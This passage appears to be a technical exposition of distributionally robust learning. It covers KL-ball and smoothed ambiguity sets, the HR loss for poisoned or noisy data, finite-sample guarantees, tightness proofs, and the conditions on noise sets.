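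Liu and colleagues show that this kind of failure can occur even when the loss is jointly continuous in the model and the data. They take z uniform between −1 and 1, a model parameter x between 0 and 1, and the loss x² sin(z/x), set to zero when x = 0. Every model has an expected loss of zero, because the positive and negative values cancel. But for almost any sample, some small x puts every observed z/x near a trough of the sine wave, which makes all the observed losses close to −x². Every distribution in the KL ball puts at least exp(−r) of its weight on the observed points, and the loss elsewhere is at most x². The forecast is therefore close to (1 − 2 exp(−r))x², which is negative for any r below log 2, about 0.69. For such r, a learner who minimises the forecast gets one below the true expected loss with probability 1 at every sample size. This answers a question that Van Parys and colleagues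 had left open.

The shortfall in this example can be tiny, because x may have to be extremely small. *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* gives a guarantee that tolerates small shortfalls. If the loss is jointly continuous over closed and bounded sets of decisions and data, the probability that the chosen decision's expected loss exceeds its forecast by any fixed amount decays at rate r. Joint continuity limits how sharply the losses in the model class can vary. Classes that can memorise the data have no such limit, so the shortfall can be almost as large as the loss's whole range.

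### Enlarging the KL ball

The remedy is to enlarge the KL ball slightly, using the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. The smoothed KL ball contains every distribution P′ for which there is an intermediate distribution Q′ satisfying two conditions:

- Q′ is within Lévy–Prokhorov distance δ of the sample Q-hat.
- KL(Q′‖P′) is at most r.

We may shift every point of Q-hat by up to δ and move a fraction δ of the mass anywhere to get Q′. This can spread the weight of each observed point over a small region, so Q′ can be continuous and its divergence from a continuous P can be finite. The HR ambiguity set has the same two-step form, but its first step also allows for corruption.

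Smoothing raises the forecast for the memorising classifier to 100 percent if δ is above a millionth, because every training point can then shift to a place where the classifier is wrong. The forecast rises much less for an ordinary classifier. Suppose δ is 0.01 and none of the 1,000 samples in the earlier example is within 0.01 of the decision boundary. Moving 1 percent of the mass raises the error rate from 5 to 6 percent, and the KL step with r = 0.01 then raises it to 9.9 percent, compared with 8.7 percent without smoothing.

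For a closed and bounded data space, Bennouna and colleagues give this guarantee for every sample size n, drawing on a textbook by Amir Dembo and Ofer Zeitouni:

Pr(P is in the smoothed KL ball) ≥ 1 − (4/δ)^m exp(−rn)

The covering number m is the smallest number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible data points. If the data space is an interval of length 1 and δ = 0.1, each ball covers a length of 0.2, so m = 5. The forecast over this ball is valid for all models at once, with c = m log(4/δ) in the general form of the guarantee.

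The proof replaces the list of types with a finite collection of balls. Call a sample bad if P is outside the smoothed ball around it. By definition, every distribution within δ of a bad sample has a divergence from P of more than r. The steps are then as follows:

1. Cover the set of bad samples with Lévy–Prokhorov balls of radius δ, each centred on a bad sample, so that every distribution in these balls has a divergence above r.
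2. Bound the probability that Q-hat falls in any one ball by exp(−rn). This uses Chernoff's argument again, with a general score for each data point in place of the error count. Because the balls are convex, for each one there is a score that separates it from P sharply enough.
3. Multiply by the number of balls. A distribution is specified to within about δ by the approximate share of its mass in each of m small regions, which leads to a count of at most (4/δ)^m.

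In the third step, covering a subset can take more balls than covering the whole space if the centres have to lie inside the subset. We can avoid this by covering all distributions with balls of radius δ/2 and keeping only the balls that contain a bad sample. Every distribution in these balls is within δ of a bad one. The constant becomes (8/δ)^m, where m now counts balls of radius δ/2. This is the constant that Liu and colleagues give. It is larger, but an auditor can use it to get a fully explicit bound without relying on where the centres lie.

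Classical uniform guarantees depend on the complexity of the model class, often measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, whereas this guarantee depends on the complexity of the data space. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The guarantee suits a large neural network applied to data with few dimensions, but not a simple linear model applied to data with thousands.

Another possible remedy is to replace the KL ball with a Wasserstein ball, which can contain continuous distributions. Liu and colleagues cite a bound for data with d > 2 dimensions, under which a ball of radius (r/c)^(1/d) contains P at rate r, where c depends on d and P. If c were 1, a rate of r = 0.01 would require a radius of 0.22 in three dimensions and 0.63 in ten. In the smoothed KL ball, the dimension affects the constant in front of the exponential but not r or δ.

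As δ shrinks to zero, the forecast for each model falls towards the plain KL forecast, which no valid forecast can beat, but the constant grows without limit. When the plain KL forecast fails for some model class, as in the sine example, forecasts keep improving as δ falls and none is best. Liu and colleagues warn that the forecast can be very sensitive to δ when the model class is complex. For the memorising classifier, it drops from 100 percent to about 1 percent as δ falls below a millionth. The theorem still holds there, but the constant is so large that the guarantee is empty at 1,000 samples.

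### Fixed or shrinking r

If r stays at 0.01, a classifier with 5 percent observed errors gets a forecast of 8.7 percent, whether it is based on a thousand samples or a million. More data reduce only the failure probability, from exp(−10) to exp(−10,000). Few users need that much confidence, and most would prefer a forecast closer to the truth. With a fixed r, the model with the lowest forecast also may not have the lowest expected loss, even with unlimited data.

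Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, asked whether a cleverer forecast could avoid this. They allowed the forecast to depend on n in any way, within a broad class of smooth rules, and found the best one for each speed at which the failure probability might fall. Writing the target failure probability as exp(−a), where a depends on n, they obtained three cases for data with finitely many outcomes:

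| Growth of a | Best forecast | Converges to the true loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than n | Worst-case loss, whatever the data | No |
| Like rn | KL forecast with radius r | No |
| Slower than n, but without limit | Average loss + √(2a/n × variance of the loss) | Yes |

If the failure probability decays exponentially, the forecast must therefore stay conservative permanently. A user who wants the forecast to converge has to accept a slower decay.

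When its radius is small, the KL forecast becomes the variance penalty in the last case. For P′ close to the sample, KL(Q-hat‖P′) is approximately half the sum of (p′_i − q_i)²/q_i. The distributions for which this is at most a/n form an ellipsoid, and the largest expected loss over the ellipsoid is the average loss plus √(2a/n) standard deviations of the loss. Of two models with the same average loss, the one whose losses vary less therefore gets the lower forecast.

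Many applications need only a constant failure probability β, such as 0.001. For one fixed classifier, Chernoff's inequality gives this with r = log(1/β)/n, which is 6.9/n when β = 0.001. With 5 percent observed errors, the forecast is 8.0 percent at 1,000 samples, 5.9 percent at 10,000 and 5.3 percent at 100,000. For large n, the excess over the observed rate shrinks like 1/√n, consistent with the variance formula. The table does not strictly cover the constant case, because a no longer grows. Bennouna and Van Parys credit this case to Henry Lam and to John Duchi and colleagues, who use an ellipsoid whose radius also shrinks like 1/n.

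The smoothed ball allows the same choice for all models, because its guarantee holds for every n and every r. Setting r = (m log(4/δ) + log(1/β))/n keeps the failure probability at most β. Liu and colleagues observe that a radius of order 1/n is enough here, without the restrictions on the model class that the earlier results need. If δ is fixed, some excess remains however large n is. To remove it, δ must also shrink, but slowly enough that n grows faster than m log(4/δ). *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* shows that, under conditions on the loss and the noise, suitable schedules exist for a related problem in which the data contain noise from a known source.

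A fixed r is useful for repeated forecasts. Suppose an operator updates the forecast for one fixed classifier after every new sample, starting at the thousandth. With r = 0.01, the failure probabilities of all the updates, however many there are, add up to less than 0.5 percent, so the chance that any forecast is ever too low is also less than 0.5 percent. If each update instead has a failure probability of 0.001, the sum reaches 1 after a thousand updates and no longer gives a useful bound on that chance. An intermediate choice is to let a grow like 2 log n. The failure probabilities are then at most 1/n² and add up to about 0.1 percent from the thousandth sample onwards, and the forecast still converges to the true error rate.

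## Combining the two bounds into one guarantee

The HR ambiguity set accounts for both corruption and sampling error, whereas the corruption bound accounts only for corruption and the KL forecast only for sampling error. To construct the set, one works backwards from the observed sample, P-hat, first through the corruption and then through the sampling.

The set contains every distribution P′ for which some intermediate distribution Q satisfies two conditions:

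- LP_N(P-hat, Q) ≤ α, so Q could have been the clean sample.
- KL(Q‖P′) ≤ r, so P′ could plausibly have generated Q.

The HR loss of a model is its largest expected loss over all such P′. It equals the corruption bound when r is zero, and the KL forecast when α is zero and N contains only the zero shift.

Only the sampling is random. The limits on the adversary hold with certainty, so allowing for corruption raises the forecast without adding another way for it to fail.

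### From 5 percent to 11.2 percent

In the earlier example, the fixed classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 observed samples, an adversary may have replaced 2 percent of the samples, and there is no noise. The corruption step raises the error rate from 5 to 7 percent. With r = 0.01, the HR loss is the largest error rate within KL divergence r of 7 percent, which is about 11.2 percent.

The failure probability is still at most exp(−10). The adversary replaced at most 20 samples, so the clean sample had at most 20 more errors than the observed one. The KL forecast rises with the number of errors, so the forecast from 70 errors is at least as high as the forecast from the clean sample. By Chernoff's inequality, the forecast from the clean sample is too low with probability at most exp(−10). This bound holds even if the adversary knows P and sees every clean sample before acting.

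Sampling adds 4.2 percentage points here, compared with 3.7 for clean data, because the number of errors varies more at an error rate of 7 percent than at 5. If 30 of the correctly classified points are also close enough to the decision boundary that an allowed shift could move them across it, the corruption step gives 10 percent and the HR loss is 14.8 percent.

With r = 6.9/n, which keeps the failure probability at or below 0.001, the HR loss is 10.4 percent at 1,000 samples and 7.1 percent at a million. As the number of samples grows, the loss approaches 7 percent rather than 5 percent.

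The two steps can also be done one after the other for graded losses. Bennouna and Van Parys prove in Lemma 3.5 that the HR loss is the KL forecast applied to the worst distribution from the corruption step. This holds because raising the loss at any point never lowers the KL forecast, so the adversary's most harmful choice is the same for every r.

### The theorems and their conditions

The short proof for one classifier does not cover a model chosen after seeing the data. The most explicit uniform guarantee is Theorem C.4 of Bennouna and colleagues, in which the small shifts affect the test data. It has these conditions:

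- The clean sample consists of n independent draws from P, the data space is closed and bounded, and the loss is bounded.
- The adversary replaces at most a fraction α′ of the training samples, and α′ + δ ≤ α for some margin δ > 0.
- The shifts at test time belong to a set N′ that includes the zero shift, and N contains every sum of a shift in N′ and a shift of length at most δ.

Then, for every n ≥ 1,

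Pr( HR loss of θ ≥ expected test loss of θ, for every θ ) ≥ 1 − (4/δ)^m exp(−rn)

where m is again the covering number of the data space. The adversary can use any strategy within these limits, including one designed to defeat this particular training method.

Theorem 4.1 of the same paper is the shorter version, without an explicit δ. If the adversary poisons less than a fraction α of the data and the test-time shifts stay in a closed and bounded set in the interior of N, the failure probability is at most exp(−rn + constant). The proof derives this from Theorem C.4 by setting δ to the smaller of two gaps, the one between the fraction actually poisoned and α, and the one between the actual shifts and the edge of N. The poisoned fraction must therefore stay below α by a fixed margin as n grows. If the adversary always replaced one point fewer than the limit, the gap would be 1/n, and the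 "constant" would grow with n.

Theorem 3.1 of Bennouna and Van Parys has the same form, but the shifts affect the training data and the loss is the expected loss under P itself. It also requires that less than a fraction α of the data be replaced and that the shifts lie in a closed and bounded set in the interior of N. The paper assumes throughout that the loss is continuous and that the set of models is closed and bounded, which ensures that a best model exists, but the proof of the guarantee doesn't use the restriction on the models. The proof also gives a finite-sample version with a larger ambiguity set. If the adversary stays within α and N, the HR loss computed with α + δ and with N extended by δ in every direction fails to bound the expected loss with probability at most (4/δ)^m exp(−rn).

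### How the proof works

The proof of Theorem C.4 connects the observed sample to the test distribution through a chain of four links. Q′ is the intermediate distribution from the smoothed KL ball, and P_test is P after the test-time shifts.

| Link | What separates the two | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| P-hat to Q-hat | Poisoning | Corruption distance at most α′, with no shifts allowed |
| Q-hat to Q′ | Smoothing | Corruption distance at most δ, with shifts up to δ |
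| Q′ to P | Sampling | KL divergence at most r |
| P to P_test | Shifts at test time | Corruption distance zero, with shifts in N′ |

**Poisoning.** As in Theorem 2.1, pairing each clean sample with its observed version shows that this link always holds.

Only the sampling step can fail. The smoothed KL ball around Q-hat contains P with probability at least 1 − (4/δ)^m exp(−rn), so a suitable Q′ exists with at least that probability.

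**Merging the corruption steps.** Lemma C.1 shows that, as with data corrupted twice, two steps with noise sets N₁ and N₂ and replaced fractions α₁ and α₂ are equivalent to one step that allows every sum of a shift from each set and a replaced fraction α₁ + α₂. One step can reproduce any result of the two because at most a fraction α₁ + α₂ of the points move out of range in either step, and each remaining point undergoes two allowed shifts. Conversely, we can split one merged step into two by dividing each allowed combined shift into its two parts and assigning each out-of-range move at random, to the first step with probability α₁/(α₁ + α₂) and otherwise to the second, so that neither step exceeds its replaced fraction. The guarantee uses only the first direction, while the converse shows that the merged set contains nothing the two steps could not produce.

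The lemma combines the first two links into one step from P-hat to Q′, with shifts up to δ and a replaced fraction of α′ + δ.

**Exchanging noise and sampling.** The test-time shifts come after the KL step in the chain, but the HR set puts all shifts before it. By Lemma C.3, the order does not affect the largest expected loss when the loss is bounded. Bennouna and colleagues prove this with a minimax theorem, but the direction that the guarantee needs also has a shorter proof. We apply the test-time shifts to both Q′ and P, using the same random rule. Processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the shifted Q′ is still within r of P_test. We can therefore shift first and take the KL step afterwards.

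The test-time shifts now come directly after the first corruption step, so Lemma C.1 can merge the two. The merged step allows any shift that is the sum of a shift in N′ and a shift of size at most δ, and it allows a fraction α′ + δ to be replaced. By assumption, N contains all these sums and α is at least α′ + δ. The HR set therefore contains P_test, and the HR loss is at least the expected test loss for every θ at once.

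The HR set needs only two steps if α and N are slightly larger than the adversary requires. With this margin, the corruption step also covers smoothing, which is itself a small corruption and would otherwise be a third step. The proof of Theorem 3.1 is even simpler, because training noise belongs to the first link and no exchange is needed.

### Noise in the training data or the test data

Both versions of the theorem give the same 14.8 percent figure, but it bounds a different error rate in each. If an imperfect sensor recorded the training data and the model will run on accurate inputs, Theorem 3.1 applies, and 14.8 percent bounds the error rate on those inputs. If the training inputs were accurate and an attacker will alter the inputs at test time, Theorem 4.1 applies, and 14.8 percent bounds the error rate under attack.

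The direction of the shifts also differs. The learner subtracts shifts from the observed points to account for training noise, but adds them to account for test noise, which gives the points the model might receive. This makes no difference if the possible shifts form a ball around zero, but with the scale that reads up to 0.2 kg too heavy, a true weight of 5.0 kg at test time could appear as 5.2 kg. Someone who combines the inflated loss from one paper with the theorem from the other would check shifts in the wrong direction.

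Neither theorem covers shifts in both the training and test inputs, but the same lemmas do. If training inputs may be shifted by up to 0.1 and test inputs by up to another 0.1, N has to contain all shifts up to 0.2, plus the margin.

### What the margin costs

Suppose the adversary can replace 2 percent of the samples and we want the uniform guarantee with δ = 0.01. We must then set α to 3 percent and let N contain all shifts up to 0.01, even if the data have no noise. If none of the 1,000 points is within 0.01 of the decision boundary, the corruption step gives 8 percent and the HR loss is 12.4 percent. The margin adds 1.2 points to the forecast.

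The larger drawback is the number of samples required. If the data space is an interval of length 1, covering it takes 50 balls of radius δ = 0.01, and the factor (4/δ)^m is 400^50. Reducing the failure probability to 0.001 with r = 0.01 then takes about 30,600 samples. At 1,000 samples the bound on the failure probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises the requirement to about 415,000 samples. A unit square with δ = 0.01, covered by small squares as the balls, requires about 1.5 million.

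The finite-sample bound is not practical for image classifiers. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the covering number for δ = 0.01 has more than 5,000 digits, and no data set is large enough to offset the resulting constant. The theorem still gives a reason to train with the HR loss, but the evidence for trusting the forecast on images has to come from experiments.

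Changing units can sometimes reduce the constant, because δ is both a length and a fraction, as in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. Suppose N allows extra shifts of 0.1 on the interval of length 1, but α allows only another 1 percent of replacements. In the original units δ must be 0.01, and m is 50. If we measure lengths in units ten times as large, the interval has length 0.1 and the extra shift is 0.01. Then δ is still 0.01, but m falls to 5, and the required sample falls from about 30,600 to about 3,700 with no change in the forecast.

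### Why no lower forecast has the same guarantee

The HR loss is also the lowest forecast with this guarantee. Theorem 3.2 of Bennouna and Van Parys covers any rule that computes its forecast from the empirical distribution of the observed data. Suppose that, for every P and every permitted adversary, the probability that the rule's forecast is too low for some model decays at rate r or faster. Then the forecast is at least the HR loss for every model and every data set. The theorem requires α and r to be positive and the loss to be bounded and continuous in the data. The zero shift must be in the interior of N, and N must equal the closure of its interior.

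Theorem C.5 of Bennouna and colleagues gives the corresponding result for test-time shifts under the same conditions. If a rule's forecast is below the HR loss for even one model and one data set, then for some P and some adversary the failure probability decays more slowly than exp(−rn).

Both proofs construct an adversary. Suppose α is 2 percent and r = 0.01, and a rule forecasts an error rate of 10.5 percent, instead of 11.2, when the observed error rate is 5 percent. To defeat this rule, let the true error rate be 10.9 percent. With probability roughly exp(−0.0093n), the clean dataset contains 6.9 percent errors. The adversary then replaces 1.9 percent of the data points, all of them errors, with points that the classifier gets right. The learner sees exactly 5 percent errors and forecasts 10.5 percent, which is too low. The adversary leaves all other datasets unchanged. It rarely acts,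 but the failure probability still decays at a rate of only about 0.0093, slower than the required 0.01.

For a general loss, the proofs begin by lowering α and r slightly. The HR loss is continuous in both, so a small enough reduction keeps it above the rule's forecast. The worst distribution for the reduced values puts all its weight on finitely many points: the worst shifted version of each data point, and one point where the loss is at its maximum. Because there are finitely many outcomes, the method of types shows that the probability of drawing exactly the sample the adversary needs is at least exp(−r′n) divided by a power of n, where r′ is the reduced rate. In Theorem C.5, the adversary shifts the points later, when the test data arrive.

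Bennouna and colleagues call the HR loss a "tight" bound because their theorems show that no lower forecast has the same rate for every distribution and every adversary. The HR loss can still be well above the model's actual loss. If nobody tampered with the 1,000 samples, the true error rate is probably near 5 percent, and the forecast is more than twice as high.

### Adversaries who act before the sampling

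The adversary in the tightness proof waits for a sample that happens to favor it unusually well, then corrupts the sample to increase that advantage. This requires seeing the clean sample first, so the adversary is adaptive. An oblivious adversary has to corrupt the source before anyone draws the data. For example, a hacker with access to a finished training set is adaptive, while someone who plants false pages on the web without knowing which pages a learner will collect is closer to oblivious.

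An oblivious adversary first corrupts P, and the learner then draws n independent samples from the corrupted distribution. Bennouna and Van Parys therefore reverse the steps in their ambiguity set for this case, which contains every P′ for which some Q satisfies KL(P-hat‖Q) ≤ r and LP_N(Q, P′) ≤ α.

In the example, the KL step comes first and raises the error rate from 5 to 8.7 percent. The corruption step then adds 2 percentage points, giving a forecast of 10.7 percent. This is half a point below the forecast for the adaptive adversary, because the sampling allowance applies to an error rate of 5 percent rather than 7. The failure probability for this fixed classifier is again at most exp(−10).

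The corruption budget has a different meaning for oblivious adversaries, which researchers generally regard as weaker than adaptive ones. An oblivious adversary who corrupts each draw with probability 2 percent will corrupt more than 20 of 1,000 samples about 44 percent of the time, which an adaptive adversary with a strict 2 percent budget can't do. The oblivious forecast can therefore be the higher one. With 600 observed errors instead of 50, it is 68.8 percent, against 68.7 percent for the adaptive adversary. A learner who uses the adaptive bound against such random corruption also has to raise α. For the probability of exceeding the budget to decay at rate 0.01 as well, α must be about 4.3 percent, which raises the forecast to 13.9 percent. The reversed set gives 10.7 percent.

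Theorem 3.7, the guarantee for the reversed set, is weaker than Theorem 3.1. It is pointwise, so it covers one model fixed in advance, and it is asymptotic, with a failure probability of at most exp(−rn + o(n)), where o(n) is an unspecified term that grows more slowly than n. The theorem statements show that Theorem 3.7 is the pointwise one, although a sentence in the paper comparing the two gives that label to Theorem 3.1. Bennouna and Van Parys note that a uniform version follows if there are finitely many models, or if a finite grid can approximate them well enough. They do not prove that the oblivious forecast is the lowest possible.

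The reversed set has this weakness because the KL step separates smoothing from corruption, so the two cannot merge into one step as they do against an adaptive adversary. We can still add smoothing explicitly by smoothing P-hat, taking the KL step and then applying the corruption. The smoothed KL ball around P-hat contains the corrupted source with probability at least 1 − (4/δ)^m exp(−rn), and P is within corruption distance α of that source, which gives a uniform guarantee for every n. With δ = 0.01 and no points near the decision boundary, the three steps raise the error rate from 5 percent to 6, then 9.9, then 11.9 percent.

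In *On the Power of Adaptivity in Statistical Adversaries* (2022), Guy Blanc and colleagues showed that an adversary gains little by seeing the sample if the algorithm uses the data only through estimated averages, and they asked whether this holds for all algorithms. In *Adaptive and Oblivious Statistical Adversaries Are Equivalent* (2024), Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved that it does. Given any method that works against an oblivious adversary, one can collect a larger sample and run the method on a random part of it. An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample but does not know which points the learner will use, so it loses most of its advantage.

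This result does not remove the difference between 11.2 and 10.7 percent, because those forecasts compare the two adversaries at the same n and the same exponential rate, whereas the larger sample can exceed the original by a power of the original size. If a learner discards most of the data to neutralise an adaptive adversary, the failure probability depends only on the number of samples kept.

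## Checking the conditions on the noise set

The HR loss can be computed even for choices of N, α and r where neither theorem holds. The easiest condition to miss is the one on the shape of N. Read literally, it rules out noise sets that both HR papers use in their examples.

### What each result requires

The uniform guarantee and the tightness result, that no lower forecast has the same guarantee, have different conditions:

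| | Uniform guarantee | No lower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Data space | Closed and bounded | Closed and bounded |
| Loss | Bounded | Bounded, and continuous in the data |
| Shifts | Actual shifts lie in a closed and bounded set inside the interior of N | Zero shift is in the interior of N, and N is the closure of its interior |
| Replacements | Actual fraction is strictly below α | α is positive |
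| Rate | Any r | r is positive |

A shift is in the interior of N if N also contains every shift close enough to it. The interior of a ball of radius 0.1 consists of all shifts shorter than 0.1. If the actual shifts can have any length below 0.1, they are all in the interior, but the guarantee still doesn't apply, because they can come arbitrarily close to the edge. Similarly, the scale that reads up to 0.2 kg too heavy has shifts from 0 to 0.2, so N has to extend slightly below 0 and slightly above 0.2.

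N is the closure of its interior if it has no thin or isolated parts. Suppose a clock is wrong by up to 0.1 hours, or by exactly one hour because someone forgot about summer time. The noise set containing the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and the single point 1 fails the condition because the point is isolated. Replacing the point with an interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1, makes the set satisfy the condition.

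The data space must be closed and bounded so that finitely many balls of radius δ can cover it. Normally distributed measurements have no upper or lower limit, so their covering number is infinite and the finite-sample bound gives no guarantee. A learner can enforce the condition by clipping every input to a fixed range in training and in use.

The proof of tightness uses all of its conditions to construct the adversary. The proof lowers α and r slightly, so both must be positive. The adversary leaves points with the worst-case loss where they are, so the zero shift must be allowed. The most harmful shift may lie on the edge of N, which the adversary is not allowed to use, so the proof substitutes a nearby shift from the interior. Because the loss is continuous, the nearby shift is almost as harmful.

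The last step also needs the nearby shift to lead to a possible data point, but the theorems do not state this condition. Suppose the only possible data points are 0 and 1, the loss equals the data point, and N is the interval from −1 to 1. The HR loss treats every 0 as a possible 1, so it is always 1. But zero is the only shift in the interior of N that leads to a possible data point, so a forecast that ignores shifts is also valid and usually lower. The problem does not arise if N and the data space are both convex, because slightly shortening a shift then gives another possible data point.

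### Where the proof spends the margin

The finite-sample theorem of Bennouna and colleagues includes the margin δ in both α and N. Both uses come from the smoothing step, which describes a distribution by roughly how much probability falls in each of m small regions. Treating every point in a region as if it were at the centre moves it by up to δ, and N has to allow for that distance. Rounding the probabilities misplaces up to a fraction δ of the mass, which α has to cover. Even a user who is certain that nobody has poisoned the data must therefore set α above zero.

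The paper's experiments often leave no margin. In the hardest setting, Bennouna and colleagues flip 10 percent of the training labels and attack the test images with shifts of length up to 0.1. They choose α, r and the radius ε of the noise set from 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 64 combinations. The theorem gives a useful guarantee for only three of these, with α = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and a positive r. In the experiments on robust overfitting, α is zero and the test attack is as large as the training attack, so there is no margin of either kind. The theorem therefore does not certify those models, though the results are still experimental evidence.

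### Three noise sets

When there is no noise, N contains only the zero shift, so its interior is empty and neither theorem applies. Bennouna and colleagues nevertheless list the case N = {0}, α = 0 and r > 0 as having the exponential guarantee. The guarantee does hold if the data have finitely many possible values or the model is fixed in advance. It can fail for continuous data when it must cover all models at once, as Liu and colleagues showed with their sine example.

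A positive α does not help. The classifier that memorised 1,000 training points has no training errors and a true error rate of at least 99.8 percent, but its HR loss with α = 5 percent and r = 0.01 is 8.7 percent. Replacing 5 percent of the points does not affect the other 95 percent, each of which is in its own tiny region of correct predictions.

If the data can take only k values, the guarantee still holds with N = {0} and no margin, but with an extra factor of (n + 1)^k from the method of types.

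For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Bennouna and colleagues let the images shift by up to ε and hold the labels fixed. They write each label as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Because the labels are fixed, the noise set N has no thickness in the label directions of the combined space of images and labels. Its interior is therefore empty, and the theorems' conditions fail.

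This failure is only a matter of notation. The corruption distance depends only on differences between possible data points, and two different labels are always about 1.4 apart. We can add every label shift of length up to 0.5 to N without changing the HR loss, because no such shift turns one label into another. The enlarged set has a nonempty interior and satisfies the conditions for the guarantee if ε exceeds the largest actual image shift by δ and δ is at most 0.5. Tightness also holds if the images fill a convex space, such as all pixel values between 0 and 1.

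**Noisy inputs and real-valued labels.** In their regression example, Bennouna and Van Parys predict a number Y from inputs X, with the absolute error as the loss. Noise can shift X by up to ε but does not affect Y. N is flat again, but the repair for discrete labels doesn't work because real-valued labels can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

The exact uniform guarantee can fail for such a noise set. Suppose the label y is uniform between −1 and 1, and the loss is the sine function from Liu and colleagues, x² sin(y/x), where x is now the model's parameter. The loss doesn't depend on the inputs, so shifting them has no effect. As before, some small x makes every observed loss close to −x². With α = 5 percent and r = 0.01, at least 91.3 percent of the worst distribution stays at losses near −x², so the forecast is about −0.83x², while the true expected loss is zero.

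If the loss is not too sensitive to the label, most of the guarantee still holds. Suppose that changing the label by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount, and that any possible input can occur with any possible label. Allowing label shifts of up to δ then raises the inflated loss at every point, and therefore the HR loss, by at most Lδ. The HR loss for the flat noise set, plus Lδ, is therefore a valid forecast for all models, with the same failure probability as before. For the absolute error, L is 1, so a δ of 0.03 adds 0.03 to the forecast. A loss that counts every prediction outside a fixed tolerance as wrong has no finite L, so the user has to include label shifts in N.

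A second problem with the regression example is that Bennouna and Van Parys build the data space from the observed points, letting the inputs move but keeping only the observed values of Y. A new response from a continuous distribution will almost certainly differ from all of these, so the clean distribution lies outside the space. The worst-case loss can also be too low. If the observed responses run from 3 to 7 but responses can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, a model that always predicts 5 has a worst observed loss of 2 and a true worst-case loss of 5. With α = 5 percent, the corruption term is 0.10 when it should be 0.25. The user has to fix the range of responses before seeing the data.

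### How large the constant is

Suppose the data space is the unit square, the adversary replaces 2 percent of the points, and α is 5 percent. This leaves a margin δ of 0.03, so N must contain every actual shift plus any further shift of up to 0.03. In the maximum norm (the larger of the two coordinate differences), a ball of radius 0.03 is a square with sides of 0.06. Covering the unit square takes 17 of these in each direction, or 289 in all.

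The failure probability is at most (4/0.03)^289 × exp(−rn). To bring this bound down to 1 percent, rn must be at least 289 × log(133.3) + log(100), or about 1,419. With r = 0.01, that means about 142,000 samples.

The table gives the same calculation for other data spaces, with δ still 0.03:

| Data space | Covering number | Required rn |
|---|---|---|
| Unit interval | 17 | 88 |
| Unit square | 289 | 1,419 |
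| Unit square with two possible labels | 578 | 2,833 |
| Unit square with a label anywhere between 0 and 1 | 4,913 | 24,043 |
| Ten-dimensional unit cube | 17^10, or 2.0 trillion | 9.9 trillion |

Each discrete label needs its own copy of the input space, while a real-valued label counts as another dimension. Rearranging the balls cannot lower these covering numbers, because one can place 17 points more than 0.06 apart in each direction, and no ball contains two of them. The more conservative constant, (8/δ)^m with balls of half the radius, raises the requirement for the unit square from 1,419 to about 6,462.

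A user with a fixed number of samples has to raise r to meet the requirement, which raises the forecast. Suppose a two-class classifier on the unit square has 5 percent observed errors, and no data point is close enough to the decision boundary for a shift in N to move it across. The corruption step with α = 5 percent raises the error rate to 10 percent. For a failure probability of 1 percent, the HR loss is 44 percent at 10,000 samples, 18.6 percent at 100,000 and 12.4 percent at a million.

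The margin serves as both a distance and a probability, and reducing the distance margin raises the required rn much more. If the user sets the two separately by changing the unit of length, the covering number depends only on the distance margin, and the 4/δ inside the logarithm depends only on the probability margin. On the unit square, cutting the probability margin from 0.03 to 0.01 raises the required rn from 1,419 to 1,736, while cutting the distance margin by the same factor raises it to 12,237. It usually makes sense to keep α small and allow a larger N. For the two-class classifier at 100,000 samples, lowering α from 5 to 3 percent in this way reduces the forecast from 18.6 to 17.0 percent, even though r has to rise.

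### Is the bound free of the model's dimension?

The bound does not depend on the number of model parameters. On the unit square, the required rn is 1,419 whether the model has ten weights or ten billion. The bound depends instead on the dimension of the data, which for many problems is worse than depending on the number of parameters.

Comparing the covering bound with a cruder bound, which counts models, shows how bad the covering bound can be in high dimensions. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many models. If each of K models fails with probability at most exp(−rn), the probability that any of them fails is at most K exp(−rn). With 16 bits per weight, log K is about 11.1 times the number of weights. On the unit square with two labels, the covering bound needs fewer samples than the counting bound for any network with more than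 about 250 weights. In ten dimensions, it needs more samples for any network with fewer than about 890 billion weights.

For images, the covering constant is far too large to be useful. Counting the models that can be stored gives a much smaller number, but it is still too large. The CIFAR-10 experiments use a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, a guarantee from the 50,000 training images would require an r of nearly 5,000. Even at r = 5, the forecast is above 99 percent for a classifier with no errors.

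The smoothing step only needs to cover the region where clean data can fall, and real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Restricting the cover to that region could reduce the sample size the covering bound requires. But the user would have to know a suitable region in advance, and if it had ten or more dimensions, the required sample would still be impractically large.

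### Fewer dimensions or fewer models

One remedy is to reduce each input to a few features before training. The rule that computes the features must not depend on the training data, so it has to come from prior knowledge or from other data. Because the model takes only the features as input, the guarantee still covers its true expected loss. The noise set must also be restated in terms of the features, since a small change in an image can cause a large change in a feature.

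Even with only two features, the covering number is large when there are many classes. With ten labels on the unit square, it is 2,890. Given 50,000 samples and the same margins, a classifier that makes no errors on the observed data gets a forecast of about 36 percent. Reducing the images to two features also discards any information those features miss.

The required rn is much smaller if the learner is restricted to a short list of models fixed before the data arrive. A list of K models adds only log K to the requirement, and log K is 6.9 for a thousand models. This guarantee needs no covering number or margin, so N may have any shape that includes the actual shifts. However, the list may not contain a good model.

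### A separate sample for a finished model

The best remedy for images is to finish training first and then evaluate the model on new data. Most of the conditions no longer apply when the model does not depend on the evaluation sample. The draws must still be independent, the loss must be bounded, N must contain the actual shifts, and α must be at least the fraction replaced. But N can be flat or contain only the zero shift, the data space can be unbounded, and α needs no margin above the fraction replaced.

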